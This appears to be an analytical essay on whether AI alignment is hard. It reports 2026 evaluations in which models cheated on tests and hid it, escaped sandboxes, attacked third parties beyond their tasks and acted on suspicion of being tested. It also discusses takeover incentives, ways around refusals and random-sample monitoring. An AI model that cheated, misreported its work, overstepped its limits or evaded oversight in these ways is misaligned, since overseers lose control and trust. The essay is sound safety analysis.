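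Another set of AISI tests fits the pessimistic accounts less well. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI gave five leading models 475 test runs each. All five sometimes took forbidden shortcuts, and when asked afterwards they admitted it less than half the time. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. But stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, and AISI thinks training made more difference than capability. If greater intelligence always widened the gap between what developers want and what a system does, the strongest model should have been among the worst.

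Developers can't simply train models to give up sooner, because they also want them to finish tasks. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more likely to carry on without permission and less reliable in describing what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at working until a task was finished. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was difficult to balance this persistence against the need for permission. In this case, the developer caught the problem before release.

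### Good behaviour in new situations

Later models have done much better on some of the same problems. Anthropic put its models into more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, which is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

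| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 still did it in more than 50 scenarios. But the rate fell from 39% to 3.1% within three releases, while the models were becoming more capable. MacAskill and Pope would predict this, since both stress that developers can watch a system and correct it. The fall also fits Christiano's expectation that deliberate selection will work for a long time before it fails.

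OpenAI reports a similar improvement. After one of the 2026 incidents, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while Astra did so 0% of the time. Astra also produced about half as many serious warning flags as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 everyday programming tasks, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

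These results are encouraging, but AISI's tests suggest that the good behaviour sometimes doesn't extend to situations unlike the ones developers had in mind. Astra stayed within its limits far better than its predecessor, Sol, in the earlier test. In a different simulation, though, it completed an attack on a third party outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. These attacks became much less frequent when AISI spelled out that anything not on the list was off limits. Astra may have learned to respect clear boundaries without learning to infer unstated ones.

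Kutasov and colleagues provide better evidence that good behaviour can spread. In their experiments, training a model on advice to users about ethical dilemmas improved its own conduct when it faced temptation. This is close to the reverse of emergent misalignment, and the theory of Marks and colleagues predicts both effects.

### Models that suspect a test

A good test result is weaker evidence if the model detects that it is being tested. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that AISI tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that it considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Help Net Security adds that the released model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for AI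 companies, drew a similar conclusion about its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic has looked for such changes in behaviour by examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), LessWrong user cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

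Suspicion of a test affected the choices of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 about equally often, but one left the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios and the other in 21%. Test awareness therefore seems unlikely to explain all of the improvement. The comparison is only rough, because the two sets of figures come from different tests, and a model could be more suspicious in a sandbox than in an audit.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that a model behaved worse when it believed it was being tested, because it used that belief as an excuse. They recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

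### Do worried observers count only the bad cases?

Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks people who worry about alignment often treat strange or bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. Someone may cite the bad cases only to illustrate a view they hold for other reasons, but anyone who counts them as evidence should count the good cases too.

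As a point of logic this is correct, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a model's good conduct is reliable or unreliable. A reliable model passes a certain test 95% of the time and an unreliable one passes it 50% of the time. The chance that the model is reliable then becomes:

after a pass: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 66%

after a failure: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%

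The observer cannot lower the estimate after a failure without raising it after a pass. How far each result should move it depends on the test, however. Suppose that an unreliable model usually recognises the test and behaves, so that it passes 90% of the time:

after a pass: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

after a failure: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) ≈ 33%

When observers have reason to think that models recognise tests, they learn almost nothing from a pass but still learn something from a failure. Worried observers may therefore give failures more weight than passes, though they should give failures less weight than they would in a test that no model could recognise.

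Some commentary goes further than this allows. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, read this as "losing ground" because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* disputes that some of Astra's better behaviour is good news rather than a warning sign. Each argument may be sound here, since Astra shows a lot of test awareness. But someone who accepted both as general rules could read any score as bad news, and Carlsmith's charge would then be fair.

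In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from the model's misalignment is low, but he worries that the company explains away each small change. In *Claude Mythos*, he had described an earlier Mythos model as highly aligned in practical use.

Developers are tempted to overstate how well aligned their models are, because they sell them. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that a model that was only pretending to be aligned could pass many of the tests OpenAI has published. Anthropic has considered evidence both for and against its models being aligned. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that hidden, severe misalignment is very unlikely, partly based on experience with its earlier models, but also discusses how the year's incidents had made the company less certain. For that reason, the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk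 of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low".

Test results from a single model can also support either side, depending on which are quoted. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests in which OpenAI and Apollo Research found o3 withholding or distorting information. The same year, OpenAI reported that o3 had performed well across a range of Anthropic's tests for misalignment.

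### Recognisable aims

Carlsmith also argues that the misconduct seen so far has mostly served aims that people can understand. Models have deceived people or resisted shutdown to be helpful, to prevent what they took to be harm, to finish a task, or because they had slipped into a recognisable character. Some may have acquired a drive for survival or power, which is also easy to understand. He had not seen a worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a really strange goal.

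The events of 2026 mostly support what he wrote in late 2025. Astra's reluctance resembles that of an employee who dislikes an assignment and won't say so. Mythos 5 was trying to finish its task and reasoned away its doubts. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers some form of seeking reward or high scores, a motive also common among students, to be the most notable candidate for an unintended AI motive. Researchers have also found stranger habits, such as talk of goblins or a dislike of spreadsheets, but these have been fairly harmless.

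People who examine a model's behaviour look for motives they have words for, so they may describe a strange motive as a familiar one. Mythos 5's "motivated reasoning", for example, might be quite unlike a human's. Some models' private reasoning gave Carlsmith the impression of a "strange, alien mind", and he finds it plausible that the motives of today's models would look alien if people understood them better.

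Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the strangest aims to appear only when a system has far more options than today's models have. The absence of alien aims so far is therefore only weak evidence against their view. It is stronger evidence for the view of Marks and colleagues, who specifically predicted that dangerous behaviour would come from familiar human traits.

### Results that would count against each view

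Yudkowsky and Soares's view would lose support if correcting one behaviour began to improve others too. For example, a model trained to stay inside a sandbox might also become more honest about its own mistakes and more careful with unstated limits, without being trained on either. If this kept happening as models became more capable, in situations that the models took to be real, it would be hard to maintain that training mostly produces brittle proxies. Since Yudkowsky and Soares expect some failures to come only very late, they would also need to say how capable a system must be before its good behaviour counts as evidence against their view.

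Frequent emergent misalignment in ordinary training would be the hardest result for Pope and Turner to explain. The insecure-code experiments used unusual data, but if small mistakes in ordinary rewards often changed a model's behavior in unrelated areas, it would be difficult to claim that values follow rewards as predictably as they seem to in children.

Byrnes doesn't predict that today's models will be ruthless, so their ordinary good behavior isn't evidence against his view. A fairer test would use a model that had learned most of its abilities through very long reinforcement learning on tasks that reward only success, with no reward for kindness. If that model still gave up a success to spare someone harm when it was confident that nobody was checking, then human text would have supplied something that he thinks only social drives can.

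The theory of Marks and colleagues would be hard to defend if researchers found a model that, across many situations, gave up other things to pursue an aim that no kind of person or fictional machine has. The experiments on permission offer a more practical test. The theory implies that how widely misconduct spreads depends on what an act suggests about the character performing it. If cheating with permission in realistic training spread just as widely as forbidden cheating, including to prompts that look nothing like the training instructions, the character would no longer explain the spread.

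## Would somewhat wrong goals be harmful?

OpenAI's models developed an unintended fondness for goblins, which did little harm. But Mythos 5 was so determined to finish its task that it acted against real people. If training usually leaves AI systems with partly unintended goals, the harm may depend on how wrong the goals are, or on how much power the systems have to pursue them.

### How a small error could ruin everything

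Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* describes a mind that shares nearly all human values but doesn't dislike repetition. If it controlled the future, it would replay the single best experience forever. The essay also describes a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* compares getting values almost right to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% like your friend.

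Some people reply that any intelligent mind would eventually get bored. Yudkowsky thinks most goal-seeking systems would explore only as much as was useful for their goals, then repeat the best thing they had found. He thinks wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity that evolution happened to give humans.

The damage also depends on power, as an invented example shows. Suppose a future divides 100 units of resources between happiness and novelty, and its value to people is the square root of the two amounts multiplied together. The best division is 50 and 50, which has a value of 50. A system that cares only about happiness would move resources away from novelty as far as it could:

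able to move 10 units: √(60 × 40) ≈ 49

able to move all 50 units: √(100 × 0) = 0

A weak system does almost no damage, but an all-powerful one with the same goal destroys everything of value. If the all-powerful system cared about novelty just enough to leave it 10 units, the result would be √(90 × 10) = 30, a serious loss but not ruin. If people accepted extra happiness as a full substitute for novelty, nothing would be lost.

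Yudkowsky claims that more than one such omission would be ruinous on its own, but not that every error would be. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of small error. The best general argument Carlsmith has found is close to Soares's point that standards which agree on ordinary options tend to disagree about extreme ones. But he has not seen anyone work it out rigorously, and it has exceptions. For example, a system that cared at least somewhat how things went by other people's standards would not leave a world they found worthless.

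Yudkowsky now puts less weight on the possibility of goals that are almost right, because he thinks current methods are too crude to produce them. He expects training to get some parts of a goal roughly right in familiar conditions, but he expects those parts to lead to very different results in new conditions.

### Refusing instead of ruling

In November 2025 Carlsmith replied to this line of argument. He grants that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-range goals as hard as it can would leave a world that people found nearly worthless, and he finds it plausible that AI motives will be strange. But he thinks developers should build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, to resist shutdown or to escape, rather than systems that choose the future.

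Even an AI with perfect long-range values would have a reason to take control, since it could then do more good. Carlsmith therefore thinks that getting the values exactly right would make the result of a takeover pleasant but would not prevent one.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always have some use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith answers that this gives the AI a reason to take over, but other motives might outweigh it. The AI might dislike the acts that a takeover requires or want to avoid the consequences of failing. One way to write this down is to say that the AI tries only if

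p × G − (1 − p) × L − C > 0

Here p is its chance of success, G is what it would gain compared with its best permitted option, L is what it would lose by failing, and C is its aversion to the acts involved. Suppose G is 5 and L is 100:

90% chance, no aversion: 4.5 − 10 − 0 = −5.5

99% chance, no aversion: 4.95 − 1 − 0 = 3.95

99% chance, aversion of 10: 4.95 − 1 − 10 = −6.05

If the AI's chance of success is 90%, the risk of failure is enough to stop it, but at 99% only its aversion to the acts involved does. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly have in mind a superintelligence that would almost certainly succeed. Carlsmith is more concerned with systems of intermediate ability that could help with safety research, and he would keep their chances of success low by limiting what they can do.

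Developers might also keep the gain small. A system that watches other AIs for suspicious behaviour needs no aims beyond its current task. Companies want systems that pursue results over several years, but Carlsmith doubts there is much commercial demand for one that cares about the entire future of the universe. An AI that follows instructions would pursue a distant result only because someone had asked it to, and other copies would have different instructions.

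Carlsmith expects much of an AI's safety to come from aversion to certain acts. A person who won't lie will refuse to tell a lie now, even if refusing leads them to tell five lies later. Similarly, an AI that follows instructions would let people shut it down, even though it could follow many more instructions if it kept running.

Carlsmith thinks this kind of motive can contain errors and still work. Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, can be fooled by doctored images that would fool no human, so they evidently don't recognise cats the way people do. They still label most cat pictures correctly, including ones unlike those in their training. He compares picking an action that fits common-sense instructions to picking a photo with a cat in it. Choosing the whole future is more like producing the most catlike image possible, where a small error in the concept of a cat matters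 much more.

His other example is "schmonesty", an invented concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Two people's ideas of honesty also differ in unusual cases, and we may reasonably trust both. When schmonesty goes wrong, it might produce an odd remark rather than an attempt to seize power. Carlsmith says nobody has made a good argument that a slightly different set of rules would probably lead to dangerous power-seeking.

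He is right that a flaw in an AI's motives need not be fatal, but the comparison with cat pictures is weaker for a system that plans. People rarely choose ordinary photos to fool the classifier, whereas a planner searches through possible actions for one that works, and that search may lead it to the cases where its rules are wrong.

### Ways around a refusal

Writers on AI safety call this problem the nearest unblocked neighbour. An AI trained not to lie might mislead people with true statements, or build a second AI that lies for it. In the calculation above, a path that breaks none of the AI's rules has an aversion of 0. An AI with hundreds of possible paths would need rules that covered every one. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra respected stated limits much better than unstated ones, which looks like a mild version of this problem.

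Carlsmith accepts that this is a real problem for any system that pursues long-range results. He also thinks it is hard to get the strength of each rule right. If a rule is too weak, the AI will break it when the stakes are high. If the rule is absolute, the AI may become so obsessed with the tiny chance that one of its actions breaks the rule that it is useless.

Critics add that long-range aims may come with competence. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 2014 they proposed looking for ways to make highly capable AIs accept correction. This is hard because almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly told Robert Wiblin in an interview that if developers train an AI both to cure cancer and to accept correction, the goal of curing cancer creates drives that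 work against accepting correction. Harms proposes giving the AI only one goal, which is to obey the people in charge and keep them in charge.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay also prefers this plan. The commenter thinks people stick to their refusals partly because they want to be a certain kind of person, a motive close to what Byrnes calls Approval Reward, whereas current training would add rules to a system that mainly wants results. An AI whose main goal was roughly to keep people in control might even want to correct its own remaining errors. The commenter admits that the plan doesn't solve how to get training to produce that goal rather than, for example, a wish for reward.

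Yudkowsky has a more abstract reason to doubt that refusals will last. He argues that powerful agents will come to pursue one consistent goal, because anyone with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. For example, a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay for one swap after another and end up with what they started with. Carlsmith replies that an agent that refuses to lie can have perfectly consistent preferences at any given moment. He also thinks being exploitable may do little harm. Someone who wants to succeed will often gain more from a public speaking class than from making their preferences consistent.

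He takes a more ordinary form of the worry seriously. An AI that won't break the law will usually make less money than one that will, so training for profit pushes an AI toward breaking it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra became more persistent and also more likely to continue without permission, which suggests that this pressure already exists.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that AIs will reliably refuse power. He is very worried about AIs that only pretend to refuse, and his comparison with image classifiers fails completely here, because a classifier isn't trying to mislead anyone about how it will behave later. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange minds smarter than people to turn down power. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this might work, but he hopes earlier systems will help researchers find a better method before anyone builds a superintelligence.

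In his next essay, Carlsmith names manipulation as a case where small errors might matter a great deal. It takes little philosophy to see that killing everyone is forbidden, but it is much harder to say when a superintelligence explaining something to people has begun to manipulate them, especially if they can't follow what it is doing. People will probably also be working with AIs that can manipulate them well before anyone knows how to give AIs a more human understanding of manipulation.

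### What human coexistence can show

No two people have exactly the same values, yet most people live together without disaster, even when they differ in religion, politics and ideas of honesty. So values may not have to match closely to be tolerable. If an AI's values differed from ours about as much as a neighbour's do, we might expect to get along with it.

The other reading is that people get along because no one has the power to remake the world alone. Laws, rivals and the need for other people's cooperation restrain those whose values would otherwise be dangerous. Carlsmith points out that the fragility argument applies to humans as well as AI. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with pleasant illusions, outcomes that *Value is Fragile* treats as ruin. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little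 suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday matters, but if they had total power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with pleasure and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. For several stops it doesn't matter which train you take, because they all go the same way. Later the lines separate and end on opposite sides of the map.

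If the fragility argument is correct, an all-powerful human would be frightening too. Carlsmith suspects that many people would do far better with the universe than a machine that wanted only paperclips. If so, either humans have unusually similar values or small differences in values lead to disaster less quickly than the argument implies.

History gives some support to the second reading, because rulers who escaped most restraints, such as Stalin, have done terrible things. But even Stalin needed millions of people to obey him, so no human has ever had the kind of power that the fragility argument assumes. The way people treat other animals may be a closer comparison, because people have overwhelming power over them and care about them to some extent. People pamper dogs and protect some wild species, but they also keep billions of chickens in crowded sheds. This suggests that a powerful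 being's limited concern for others protects them only in part.

The balance-of-power reading offers little reassurance, because advanced AI might upset the balance. Many AIs with different goals would help people only if some of those goals included people's welfare. Yudkowsky expects that powerful AIs might make deals with one another and leave out humans, who would have nothing to offer.

A commenter on *An even deeper atheism* objects that adding beings with different values to the world isn't always bad for those already there. Each person has a smaller share of power among 8 billion people than among 800 million, but the commenter doubts that people would be better off in the smaller world. By the same reasoning, a world with billions of AIs slightly smarter than humans need not be worse, unless the AIs were warlike or naturally united against people. This is a fair objection to treating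 every difference in values as a threat, but the people added by population growth needed other people's work, company and goodwill, and AIs might not.

### Whose disapproval counts

So far "people" has meant everyone, but people disagree about religion, politics and the treatment of animals, so somebody would disapprove of almost any goal an AI might have. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) raise the further difficulty that many human values might be mistaken.

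One argument adapts a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolution may have worked like the pill. It favoured values that helped people survive and reproduce, whether or not they were correct, so learning that a value came from evolution may give us a reason to doubt it.

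Some philosophers apply this argument only to particular values, such as selfishness, the wish for retribution, or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Others apply it to all moral values. If they are right, we couldn't make a reasonable guess about which values to give an AI, since any guess would rely on the same doubtful instincts. Dale and Saad consider this broader version the least plausible, and stress that all such arguments are extremely controversial. The narrower version might still give a developer who planned to combine everyone's preferences a reason to leave out those that came from hostility to outsiders. It might also be a reason to include the preferences of digital minds, if people's reluctance to do so was only an evolved prejudice.

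How much this matters depends on how wrong human values are. If they are slightly wrong, an AI that shared them would fall short of the ideal but still do tolerably well. If they are badly wrong, giving them to a powerful AI could cause a moral catastrophe, although Dale and Saad add that it might be no worse than the catastrophes people already cause by acting on those values.

An AI could also change its own values after meeting these arguments, whether or not they are sound. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could hide the arguments from a capable system, and an AI that noticed they were missing might conclude that they must be good. If developers instead trained the AI to accept the sensible arguments, it might learn to reject favouritism towards one's own species and then go on to reject people's special concern for their friends and families. Dale and Saad prefer a parliamentary approach,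 which would give weight to several moral views.

In *Aligned to whom?*, a page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it doesn't yet matter which goal would be best for an AI, because nobody can put any particular goal into one. They add that people who disagree about nearly everything else still agree that the destruction of all life on Earth would be bad. They also worry that discussing how to use a superintelligence makes it look like a prize and encourages countries to race for it. If people learned to choose a superintelligence's goals, Yudkowsky and Soares would suggest having it pursue what all living humans would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish they were. They call this coherent extrapolated volition.

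This answer is convincing about extinction because almost everyone would want an AI to refuse to kill people or seize power, and Carlsmith's plan benefits from the same agreement. It is less convincing for lesser harms. Developers can already influence their models' behavior, though imperfectly, so it matters whose wishes the models serve. An AI that followed instructions perfectly would be dangerous if the wrong person gave them. And an AI that refused to help with something popular but cruel might be right even if most people disapproved of its goal.

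### Evidence that refusal would last

Researchers could test whether refusal extends to acts that an AI never learned to refuse. They could train a model to refuse half of a set of forbidden behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, copying itself to another computer and hiding facts from its supervisors, and then test it on the other half. They would repeat the experiment with more capable models. If the more capable models broke the untrained rules more often, they would be using their planning ability to find gaps in the training. If they broke them less often, that would be good evidence for Carlsmith's view.

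Varying the odds of success would also help. If an AI refuses to do something when it has a 50% chance of getting away with it but agrees at 99%, it was refusing mainly because it might fail, and greater ability would remove that restraint. If it refuses equally often at any odds, it would seem to object to the act itself. Longer tests could ask an agent to earn money over a simulated year, then tell it to stop halfway. Researchers would check whether the agent had made itself hard to stop, and whether any AIs it had set up to help it kept to the same limits.

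Yudkowsky and Soares object that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid such a large difference. Developers could make a system more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep checking it in use by examining a random sample of its work that it can't tell apart from the rest.

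Suppose a system carries out a million tasks and monitors check 10,000 of them at random. If the monitors would catch any misconduct in the tasks they check, and they find none, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. That is a very good record for most purposes, but it allows for up to about 300 cases in the million. Even one case would be too many if nobody could undo the act. And if none of the checked tasks gave the system a real chance to take control, the monitors would have seen only how it handled smaller temptations.
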